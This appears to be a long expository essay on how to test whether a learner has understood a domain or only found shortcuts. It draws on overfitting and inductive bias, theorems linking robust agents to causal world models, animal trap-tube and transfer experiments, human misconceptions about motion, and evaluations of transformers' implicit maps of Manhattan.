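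Newton's mechanics correctly predicted an unseen state in the case of Neptune, but that success did not show that the theory would fail close to the Sun. Newton's laws are extremely accurate where Uranus and Neptune move, while close to the Sun their small error accumulates until astronomers can measure it. The success also did not show that Le Verrier had the details of Neptune right. He placed it at about 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the true figure is about 30. His calculation gave a good direction for 1846 but would have given poor ones for later decades.

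### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a defective method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. Measurements contain errors, so a good theory will almost never match them perfectly, and one that does has probably fitted the errors as well as the underlying pattern. A theory cannot have overfitted data that the theorist never used, so success on those data is reassuring.

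The falling object shows how much damage overfitting can do. Suppose there is no air and that the measurements at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds are alternately 20 centimetres too high and 20 centimetres too low. A curve of the form d = ct², with one free parameter, misses every measurement slightly. A polynomial of degree four has five free parameters and passes exactly through all of them. At 10 seconds, the first curve is wrong by about 0.3 metres and the polynomial is wrong by 294 metres. (Alternating errors are the worst case. If all five measurements were 20 centimetres too high, the polynomial would also be only 20 centimetres too high at 10 seconds.)

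Scientists can guard against this without waiting for new data. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, discuss a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that provides a way to estimate, from the existing data, how accurately a type of curve will predict. In its usual form, the estimate is a measure of fit minus the number of adjustable parameters. But it applies to new data from the same source, so if all the measurements lie between 1 and 5 seconds, it doesn't show how accurate a prediction for 10 seconds will be.

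The number of parameters is also a poor guide to whether a neural network has overfitted. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which networks with millions of parameters learned randomly assigned labels perfectly, but networks of the same design generalised well when they learned real labels. A network that can overfit has not necessarily done so, and ordinary held-out data are enough to check whether it has. If overfitting were the only danger, testers would have little need for states outside the training range.

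### Even numbers and emeralds

Perfect measurements would leave a different problem. In the late 1990s the psychologist Gary Marcus described networks that learned to return whatever binary number they received, but saw only even numbers in training. Binary numbers use only the digits 0 and 1, and even ones end in 0. With four digits there are eight even numbers, from 0000 (zero) to 1110 (fourteen), and at least two simple rules fit them all:

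| Input | Copy every digit | Copy all but the last, then write 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 (6) | 0110 (6) | 0110 (6) |
| 1010 (10) | 1010 (10) | 1010 (10) |
| 0111 (7) | 0111 (7) | 0110 (6) |

The rules agree on all eight even numbers, so the training data do not determine the answer for seven, an unseen state, and more training on even numbers cannot help. Marcus's networks generalised to even numbers they had not seen, but tended to write 0 at the end of odd ones. Training changes a connection from an input only when that input is active. The last input digit was always 0, which counts as inactive, so its connections never changed. The correct last output was also always 0, so training made the networks produce 0 there whatever the other digits were. Marcus argued that people, by contrast, readily infer that they should copy the input.

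The two rules in the table are a tiny sample of those that fit the training data. There are eight odd inputs, each with sixteen possible outputs, so 16⁸ rules, or about 4.3 billion, agree with the data. Exactly one sixteenth of these rules give each possible output for the input 7, so counting them gives no reason to prefer the output 7 over 6 or any other. A learner that gives an answer must favour some of these rules over others. This preference among rules that fit the data equally well is the learner's inductive bias.

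The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, but they imply different colors for every emerald that nobody has examined by then.

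Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be rejected just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which terms one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". Marcus's rules depend on the starting point in a similar way. Writing 0 at the end looks like a strange exception to copying, but in arithmetic it means halving a number, dropping any remainder and doubling the result, which is a natural operation. Goodman's own solution was an inductive bias toward terms that people have often used successfully in past predictions.

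A correct answer about an unseen state thus always depends on both the data and the bias. It is evidence that the bias suits the domain, at least for that state. It can still be evidence of understanding, since human learners also need a bias, which they get from evolution and upbringing. But a tester who marks "6" as the wrong answer to 7 relies on a view of what the system should have learned from the examples.

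### Language models with the same score

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word or symbol, given the text so far. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that its training data leave some of its behaviour open even when they are unlimited. The usual training objective is equivalent to reducing the quantity

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

where p(x) is the true probability of a sequence x, q(x) is the probability that the model gives it, and the sum runs over all sequences. This quantity is zero when the model matches the true probabilities exactly. A sequence that never occurs has p(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum.

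One example is a language whose sentences consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. The numbers of a's and b's must match, and an a can never follow a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so its probability in training is zero, but a network given this prompt still computes a continuation. One model might add bb, which makes three a's and three b's, and another might stop at once. If both models handle every possible sentence in the language correctly, both score perfectly, and no further data from the language could distinguish them.

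Statisticians call a property identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. How a model treats impossible prompts is not identifiable. Reizinger and colleagues confirmed experimentally that transformers with the same minimal loss can differ widely on such prompts. They attribute the better-than-chance performance of ordinarily trained models to inductive bias.

Hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero in real text, so the argument would have little practical interest if it depended on such prompts. If every sequence has some probability, unlimited data single out one distribution. Reizinger and colleagues reply that models can be extremely close by the measure above and still behave very differently on rare prompts. Suppose that a type of prompt occurs once in a billion texts and the right next word has a probability of 99%, but a model gives that word 1% and a wrong word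 99%. If the model is perfect everywhere else, this mistake adds only about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ to KL(p‖q), which no realistic test of average performance would detect.

They prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from an idealised distribution that has this ability and construct a second one that differs only on a few sequences in the form of such prompts. On those sequences, they swap the most likely answer with the second most likely. Long prompts of any particular form are so improbable that the two distributions can be arbitrarily close, even though the second gives wrong answers on those prompts.

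This shows that a low loss does not guarantee good behaviour on unseen prompts, though not that real models behave badly on them. If anything, it supports using extrapolation tests, because they measure something that the average score on ordinary text barely constrains.

### Robust decisions and causal models

Other theorems run in the opposite direction. They assume that a system succeeds under a wide range of new conditions and derive what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff. They describe its environment by a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Their main assumptions are:

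- The environment has a fixed set of variables, each with finitely many values, and the set includes all common causes.
- The agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its payoff. This covers forecasting and classification but leaves out steering a car.
- The best way to decide depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent knows what has changed and decides well after every "local intervention" and every random mixture of them. A local intervention fixes, shifts or otherwise changes a variable without regard to the values of the others.

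Under these assumptions, Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent always decides optimally, its decisions determine the whole causal network for the variables that influence the payoff. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except those with finely tuned numbers that hide a variable's effect. If the agent falls short of the optimum by at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate network. This network may lack weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal network is enough to find nearly optimal decisions.

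The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind, and the barometer from the discussion of what-if questions can illustrate it. Suppose that there is a storm on 30% of days and that moving the needle has no effect on the weather. A warning is worth 4 points more than silence if there is a storm and 1 point less if there is none. The tester tells a forecaster that somebody will hold the needle low. With probability q, the weather will take its course, and otherwise somebody will also prevent any storm. (The theorem requires good decisions under interventions that nobody could carry out.) The average advantage of a warning is

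q × (4 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.7) − (1 − q) × 1 = 1.5q − 1,

so a good forecaster starts to warn when q passes 2/3. A tester who sees the switch at 2/3 and knows the payoffs can work backwards to the 30%. If the switch comes at the same point when somebody holds the needle high, then the needle does not affect the storm.

A forecaster that assumes forcing the needle low brings storms on 80% of days starts to warn at q = 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3 it warns when it would do better not to, and at q = 1/2 each warning loses it a quarter of a point on average. Because the causal mistake loses points, a forecaster that never loses points in this way cannot be making it.

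Records of needle readings and storms would not be enough to train such a forecaster, because any number of them would generally be compatible with causation in either direction. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to interventions involves a hidden problem of causal discovery. To solve it, the learner needs data from interventions or a further assumption, which is again an inductive bias.

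"Robust agents learn causal world models" concludes that there is no robust control without "understanding", in the sense of learning a causal model. This holds only in a limited sense of "learning". The theorem shows that someone who knew the agent's decisions under every intervention could reconstruct the causal network from them. A table of optimal decisions for all interventions would also satisfy the theorem, so the result does not show understanding on a model-based account.

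### General agents and their goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals and keeps the environment fixed. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state can be reached from every other, there are at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states do not change over time. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of these probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), where the agent takes action a in state s and moves to state s′. This definition does not require an internal structure that the system uses.

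The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

They estimate the probability that taking action a in state s leads to s′ by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both involve returning to s and taking a many times, say 100. The agent achieves one goal if the result is s′ at most k times and the other if it is s′ more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of them. If the true probability is 0.3, the best agent will choose "more than k" while k is below about 30 and "at most k" for larger k. The value of k at which the agent switches, divided by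 100, is therefore roughly the probability. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.007 if it can handle 10,001. For a rare event with P = 0.01 and goals of 101 steps, the bound is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about whether the event can happen. Richens and colleagues accept that competent agents need not know about improbable transitions, and these are often the ones that lead to unseen states.

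No such result holds for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent can be optimal by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely that is. Richens and colleagues show that its choices give no informative bound on the probabilities. If a predictor outputs probabilities for the next state, those outputs are already a world model in their sense, so the theorem is informative about systems that only act.

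They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. So a few failures don't necessarily mean that an agent lacks the information.

Success at new goals requires less causal knowledge than success under interventions. Suppose one of two features of a state, X or Y, causes the other within a single moment. An agent with the right transition probabilities can plan for any goal without knowing which feature is the cause, but it needs to know this if someone changes X directly. In this setting, a test with new goals would not reveal the barometer predictor's error.

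### A guarantee for longer inputs

A theorem can also guarantee extrapolation if it specifies the learner's bias. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a transformer that has learned to check short plans can check longer ones. A plan is a list of actions. It is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the last one leads to the goal.

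Huang and colleagues described a class of tasks that a transformer can solve by counting or by looking at nearby positions. Under an idealised form of training, transformers provably generalise to longer inputs on these tasks. In practice, they fail to do so on some tasks outside the class, such as deciding whether the number of a's in a sequence is odd or even, or finding the last relevant symbol in a sequence, however far back it is.

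Suppose a plan adds coloured balls to a bag and takes them out. If no action may add a colour that is already there or remove one that is not, a checker can tell whether the bag holds a red ball by counting additions and removals. If such redundant actions are allowed, counting is not enough, and the checker must find the last action that added or removed red. Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to check arbitrarily long plans when redundant actions are ruled out. They also prove that transformers should not be expected to learn this for some kinds of plans that allow redundant actions. Their experiments agree with both results.

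Their guarantee also covers plans with more objects than any in training. For tasks of the right class, there is a threshold N₀ such that, for every length m above it, a transformer chosen on inputs of length m/2 is correct on all inputs up to length m. The learner considers only limited-precision transformers that treat positions and object names by their relative order. From those that are correct on every training input, it selects the one with the lowest penalty for complexity and for links between distant positions. These restrictions exclude the counterparts of "copy all but the last, then write 0". Sarrof and colleagues note that without limited precision, no penalty would let a learner identify the right procedure from finite data.

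The theorem's guarantee does not apply to real training. Training adjusts a network step by step and does not search for the least complex one, developers never have all the short inputs, and real networks only approximate the idealised components the theorem assumes. The threshold may also be far beyond the lengths that matter in practice.

### Fixed state spaces and planned tests

All three positive results depend on fixing in advance what kinds of states are possible. Richens and Everitt exclude changes that introduce new variables. Richens and colleagues assume a finite list of states. Sarrof and colleagues allow plans and sets of objects to grow without limit, but keep the types of action and the possible properties of objects fixed. The negative argument about language models requires only a set of symbols, and a larger space of prompts would give models more ways to differ.

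This assumption leaves out cases like Le Verrier's prediction of Vulcan. He searched among arrangements of masses that obey Newton's laws, but the explanation for Mercury's orbit was not among them. An agent could likewise meet every condition in these theorems for the variables on a tester's list and still fail when something not on the list affects the outcome.

The theorems also require success over a range of conditions, which a single correct answer cannot show. In the even-number example, answering 7 for the input 7 eliminates fifteen sixteenths of the remaining rules, but about 268 million still fit. One of these goes wrong only later, as Wittgenstein's pupil does. It copies every number up to 8 and writes 0 as the last digit of any larger number.

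Further correct predictions add evidence only if they could have been wrong. Suppose a system that has learned the rule answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and one using a shortcut does so 50% of the time. A single correct answer is 1.9 times as likely from the first system as from the second. Ten correct answers are about 600 times as likely, provided the shortcut succeeds or fails independently on each question. If the ten questions are so alike that the shortcut gets them all right or all wrong, ten correct answers are hardly stronger evidence than one.

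In 2000, the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Yi-Min Wang turned the prediction of unseen states into a method for comparing scientific models, which they called the generalisation criterion. The researcher first fits each model's free parameters to results from one set of experimental conditions. The researcher then keeps those parameters fixed, uses each model to predict the results under new conditions, and chooses the model with the most accurate predictions. Busemeyer and Wang advise choosing new conditions for which the models make different predictions.

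For falling objects, the researcher might fit every model to hammer drops of one to five seconds, then test them on a twenty-second drop, a feather and a drop on the Moon. A table continued with straight lines fails on the long drop. A formula that has the right air resistance for hammers but omits the object's shape and weight fails on the feather. A model with the Earth's gravity built in fails on the Moon. A model that predicts all three correctly has much better support than one that predicts three long hammer drops correctly. But the criterion only ranks the models that the researcher has thought to compare, and it cannot rule out a shortcut that happens to work under all the chosen conditions.

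## Transfer tests in animals and people

Comparative psychologists also look for new conditions in which rival explanations predict different results. They need these tests because an animal cannot explain how it solved a problem. In a transfer test, the experimenter trains an animal on one task, then gives it another with the same principle but different surface features. The animal should still succeed if it has grasped the principle, but fail if it has only learned a habit tied to the old features.

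In a test described by Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, an animal sees food attached to two strips of cloth, one of which has a gap in the middle, and must pull the unbroken strip. Cotton-top tamarins (small monkeys) and pigeons both needed more than a hundred trials to learn this kind of task. The tamarins then mostly chose correctly when experimenters changed the colour, shape and texture of the cloth. Pigeons failed when the colour and shape changed, so they had probably learned what the right strip looked like. It is still unclear whether the tamarins understood the task, because the rule "avoid a gap between yourself and the food" works in nearly all of these tests, and an animal can follow it without knowing why a gap matters.

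### The trap tube

The best-known apparatus is a transparent horizontal tube with a hole in the middle of its underside and a small trap below the hole. The experimenter puts food in the tube, to one side of the hole, and gives the animal a stick. The food comes out of the end of the tube if the animal pushes it away from the hole, but falls into the trap if the animal pushes it towards the hole.

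In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) gave this task to four capuchins that already used sticks to push food out of a plain tube. Each had 140 trials. Three never did better than chance, but the fourth, Rb, succeeded on 95% of its last 60 trials.

Rb could have learned to push the food away from the hole, or to put the stick into the end farther from the food. With the hole in the middle, both rules always lead to the same choice, like Marcus's two rules for even numbers. They lead to different choices when the hole is near the left end and the food lies just to the right of it. The food is then closer to the left end, so an animal following the distance rule inserts the stick from the right and pushes the food into the trap. On a tube with the hole off-centre, Rb got the food only 20% of the time.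 Guessing would have given 50%, so Rb was applying the wrong rule fairly consistently.

Chimpanzees did better on this test. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) found that two of their five animals learned the original task. With the hole off-centre, one made a single mistake and the other made three in 30 trials. Limongelli and colleagues took this as evidence against the distance rule and for causal understanding. But the chimpanzees might have used the distance rule at first and learned another one after a mistake or two. They could also have pushed the food away from the hole without knowing what the hole does.

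Experimenters tried to exclude that last possibility by turning the tube upside down, so that the trap was on top and could not catch anything. They reasoned that an animal that understands traps should no longer care which end it uses. Daniel Povinelli and a colleague tried this with Megan, the only one of their four chimpanzees to solve the original task. She still put the stick into the end farther from the food on 39 of 40 trials. The researchers concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked. Povinelli drew on 27 experiments of various kinds to argue that chimpanzees know little or nothing about things they cannot observe, such as gravity and force.

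### Adult humans and the harmless trap

In 2005, the psychologists Francisco Silva, Dana Page and Kathleen Silva gave ten American university students a similar tube with chocolates in it. When a trap worked and the problem had a solution, the students chose correctly on all 50 trials. When the traps were upside down and the chocolate was closer to one end, they put the stick into the farther end on 36 of 40 trials, nearly as often as Megan did.

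The students preferred the farther end even when the tube had no trap (16 of 20 trials). When a harmless trap was present and the chocolate was in the middle, they used both ends equally. They evidently wanted to push the chocolate the shorter distance and were not reacting to the harmless trap.

Silva and colleagues also showed 19 students diagrams of a table on which a person can rake in food from either side. One side had a hole placed where the food could not fall into it. In one version of the problem, 15 students chose the side without a hole, and in the other, 16 did. In each version, the same number of students wrote that this choice made losing the food less likely. People may avoid even a harmless hole because they know that food can fall into holes.

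These results make Megan's behaviour much weaker evidence that she lacked understanding. Suppose an animal with a blind habit always uses the farther end, while one that understands traps does so 90% of the time, as the students did. The animal with the habit is then only about 2.9 times as likely to choose the farther end ten times in a row. The results do not show that chimpanzees understand traps, though. Most chimpanzees kept losing food to working traps, which the students avoided from the start, and that failure is harder to reconcile with understanding.

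Seed and colleagues point out that the underlying flaw is that an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. An animal that uses both ends equally is no easier to interpret, since it may be guessing. In the raking task, Silva's team tested a cat that quickly learned to avoid a working hole and then became indifferent when the hole was harmless. By the usual reasoning, the cat understood holes better than most chimpanzees do, but the team thought it more likely that the reasoning was flawed.

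### Tubes that demand opposite responses

In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006), Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton designed a tube in which an animal that chooses wrongly always loses the food. Rooks, which are relatives of crows, do not normally use tools in the wild. The tube had two traps, one on each side of the food, and the bird chose which way to pull the food. A black disc at the bottom of a trap kept the food in it, while a disc at the top let the food slide across. Without a disc, the food fell straight through and the bird could eat it.

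| Design | The two traps | Other change | Where to pull the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disc at the bottom; disc at the top | None | Across the top disc |
| B | Disc at the bottom; no disc | None | Through the open trap |
| C | Disc at the top; no disc | Plugs block both ends of the tube | Through the open trap |
| D | Disc at the top; no disc | The tube rests on the shelf, so food cannot fall out | Across the top disc |

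Seven of the eight rooks learned design A or B in 30 to 140 trials, then solved the other immediately. They could have done so by avoiding the disc at the bottom. Designs C and D remove that disc and require opposite responses to the same pair of traps. A rook that always pulls towards the top disc gets every trial right in D and every trial wrong in C. Six of the seven rooks performed at chance on both designs, and the seventh, a female, solved both.

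She probably didn't succeed by luck. Each of these designs had 20 trials, and a bird that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. Its chance of doing so on both designs is about 0.04%, and the chance that at least one of seven guessing birds would do so is about 0.3%. Tebbich and colleagues nevertheless call the result only suggestive. They think she may have abstracted a rule without understanding any unobservable forces. Six of the seven birds passed one transfer test and failed the next two, so a tester who stopped after the first would have greatly overestimated them.

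In a similar experiment by Seed and colleagues, chimpanzees could move the food with their fingers through slots in a box. All eight solved the first task, but only one passed both C and D. Chimpanzees tested earlier had found the trap tube much harder, perhaps because they also had to control a stick. *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes* likewise found that apes moved food through a maze better with their fingers than with a tool. The study suggests that keeping track of the tool and the traps at once may overload the apes' attention.

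Another control tests whether a visual cue alone would be enough for apes to learn the task. Seed's group gave six chimpanzees and six bonobos a choice between a broken and an unbroken string, and eight of the twelve learned to pull the unbroken one. The experimenters also hid the middle of both strings under a lid and stuck a broken and an unbroken string on top, directly above the real ones. These strings looked nearly the same as the real ones and predicted the food just as well, but none of the twelve apes learned to use them in 100 trials. This counts against the idea that the apes had merely associated the sight of a gap with failure.

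Seed and colleagues conclude that some animals represent properties such as solidity and continuity, which are more abstract than a particular appearance but do not require words or scientific concepts. Povinelli (2020) remains sceptical, arguing in *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?* that comparative psychologists are stuck on conceptual problems they have largely failed to acknowledge. Higher-order thought about objects depends on perceptual representations of those objects, so it is hard to find behaviour that only the higher-order thought could produce.

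### A ball leaving a curved tube

Adults do badly on some questions about everyday motion. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. One problem showed a ball shot through a curved tube lying flat. Once the ball leaves the tube, no wall pushes it sideways, so it moves in a straight line. Many students drew a path that kept curving. McCloskey and colleagues found that over half of the students had striking misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses.

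The error depends on how the experimenter tests for it. People tend to predict a straight path when told that the same drawing shows water leaving a garden hose. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* describes an experiment in which people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball as it came out of the tube. A person can therefore have a false belief about the ball's path and still put a hand in roughly the right place.

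Accuracy also does not rise steadily with age. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the problem to college students and to children between 4 and 12. The youngest children did as well as the students, and the schoolchildren did worse. The equal scores are not good evidence that a four-year-old knows as much about motion as a college student.

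Around 1990, the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur found that many of his students could calculate the currents in a complicated circuit but could not say what happens to three light bulbs when someone closes a switch that bypasses one of them. In 2002, Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak reported that Korean students who had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, about 1,500 on average, used the formulas without much difficulty but still had many common misconceptions about mechanics. The number of problems a student had solved made little difference to these misconceptions.

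Each of those problems was an unseen state in the sense that its numbers or arrangement were new to the student. But it came from the same source as the practice problems and could be solved by the same procedure, so success on it resembles a network's success on held-out data.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call transfer near when the new situation closely resembles the old one, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car with a familiar design. They call it far when the two situations seem unrelated, as when a chess player applies a principle of strategy to politics. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that a century of debate over whether far transfer occurs made little progress because researchers did not specify in what respect the transfer was far.

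They distinguish nine dimensions. Three concern what the learner transfers: how specific or general the skill is, what change in performance the researcher measures, and how much the learner must remember without help. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task, such as writing or handling objects. Going from drawing a ball's path to catching the ball changes the field of knowledge only a little but changes the form of the task a lot. Going from gravity to electrical attraction could do the reverse.

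A 1980 experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak shows how much the demand on memory can matter. People had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would damage healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. About 30% of them solved the medical problem unaided, but roughly 75% did so when told that the story might help. Most of those who failed without the hint could evidently use the principle but had not noticed that it applied.

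Detterman (1993) denies that people regularly transfer what they learn. Barnett and Ceci find substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but say that researchers have not tested the critical conditions for many important questions. They think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size. If Detterman is even partly right, anyone who requires unaided far transfer for understanding must conclude that a great many people do not understand what they have learned.

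### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". On an ability-based account of understanding, competence is a general ability and performance is one display of it.

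Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers have neglected the distinction between performance and competence when they compare people with machines. He gives the example of infants, who may drop their favourite toys because they lack control of their hands, not because they know nothing of gravity. When psychologists show them objects resting on a surface and others that appear to float, they look longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach one called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a real limit than his failure to speak.

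Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each where identical conditions would be unfair. For example, human vision is sharp only near the centre, while a machine may receive a picture that is equally sharp everywhere. A machine may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can answer as they like. Image classifiers label some patterns that look meaningless to people as familiar things, such as "armadillo". Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou found that people who had to choose among such labels picked the machine's label more often than chance. This shows that the difference in response options had exaggerated the contrast between people and machines, though not that both see the patterns in the same way.

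The distinction between competence and performance can become an excuse, because someone can always blame a failure on another hidden limit. Silva's team made this complaint about the suggestion that chimpanzees fail because they cannot keep enough causal principles in mind, since nobody can count how many they keep. An appeal to competence is useful when it names an obstacle that the tester can remove. If the system still fails without the obstacle, as Nim did, the obstacle does not explain the failure.

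People need equally careful testing. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies this criticism to AI. A critic who fails a machine for an error about a curved tube should first find out how many people make the same error. The same applies to puzzles that require working out new rules, such as letter strings and the coloured grids of the ARC tests, where human scores also depend on the test conditions.

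### Rules for an extrapolation test

These experiments suggest several rules for testing any predictor. They are easy to apply to one that forecasts how objects fall through air:

- Write down the likely shortcuts before choosing the test, and choose cases in which each one gives a definite wrong answer. "Bigger objects fall more slowly" may work for a training set full of parachutes.
- Include cases in which the same cue calls for opposite answers. A larger parachute slows a given load, but a larger solid steel ball eventually falls faster than a smaller one.
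- Make sure that a wrong answer costs something. If two answers are equally good, a preference for one of them reveals little.
- Check whether the cue alone is enough. The tester can train a copy of the system on the same numbers with the names "weight" and "area" replaced by arbitrary symbols. If the original system learns no faster than the copy, prior knowledge of what the names mean probably isn't helping it.
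- Score the first answers separately and give no feedback during the test. Otherwise the system may learn a new rule after a few mistakes, as the chimpanzees could have done with the off-centre hole.
- Say in which respects the new cases differ from the training cases. A longer fall, a fall on the Moon and the same fall described in a story are different kinds of transfer.
- Ask in more than one format, and test with and without a hint that earlier knowledge applies. A system that succeeds only with the hint has a different weakness from one that fails both times.
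- Give the same test to people who clearly understand the subject, under conditions as similar as is fair. If physicists fail it too, the fault may lie in the question.
- Report each system's results separately. An average over the seven rooks would have hidden the one bird that solved both of the hardest designs.

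## Experiments with models in worlds whose states are fully known

Experimenters write the rules of a simulated world, so they can list its possible states, keep some out of the training data, and check every prediction against the simulator. They also know exactly what the model learned from, whereas nobody has a full record of what a chimpanzee experienced before it was tested on the trap tube.

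Many of these worlds are deterministic finite automata, which have a finite list of states and a fixed rule that determines which actions are possible in each state and which state follows. Street maps and board games are examples. The obvious test of a model of such a world is whether the next action it predicts is legal, but *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can nearly always pass this test without tracking the state. In one of the paper's examples, two players drop discs into seven columns, and each column stays open until it is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

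The classic Myhill–Nerode theorem suggests a better test. For any two different states, some sequence of actions is possible from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so a tester has to examine whole continuations as well as the next step.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned the street map of Manhattan into a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A ride consists of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as N, NE or W. The state is the current intersection and the destination, which makes about 21 million states. The list doesn't include the intersections along the way, so a model has to work out the taxi's location from the origin and the turns so far.

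Researchers trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route between points from real taxi records: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million "noisy" routes (the shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic), and 91 million random walks. The models passed a simple version of the extrapolation test, in which they had to produce routes between pairs of places that had not occurred together in training. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible.

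Two further measures, compression and distinction, gave different results. To test compression, the researchers choose two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. They generate 30 continuations after one route and check whether the model also accepts them after the other, which requires giving every turn a probability above 1%. The model fails if it rejects a single turn. Distinction tests whether the model separates two different states by the continuations that are possible in only one of them. Precision is the share of continuations accepted by the model in only one state that are in fact possible only there. Recall is the share of continuations possible in only one state that the model accepts only there.

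| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression score is very strict. If each of the 30 continuations had 40 turns, the test would make 1,200 checks, and a model that rejected about one turn in 1,700 would fail half the time. The score also depends on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of 0.01%, the random-walk model gets 0.79 for compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures, which is little evidence of an incoherent map. The two shortest-route models do badly at every threshold that Vafa and colleagues tried.

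The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each model's rides. Their algorithm added real streets wherever it could, and invented a street only when a ride contained an impossible turn. The map from the random-walk model included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct rides at the same rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not random. This control does not show whether the errors came from a wrong map or from a systematic tendency to lose track of the taxi's position.

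The detour test had more practical consequences. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with another legal turn picked at random. The destination always remained reachable.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
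| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-route training rides average just under 40 turns. If the test rides are about as long, roughly two thirds of them meet no detour at the 1% rate. A score of 0.69 therefore suggests that the model failed on almost every ride that did meet one, whereas a driver who knew Manhattan would find another way.

### A good map and a lost taxi

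In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model by examining its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many rides that passed through it, then matched activations from new rides to the nearest average. This gave the right location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

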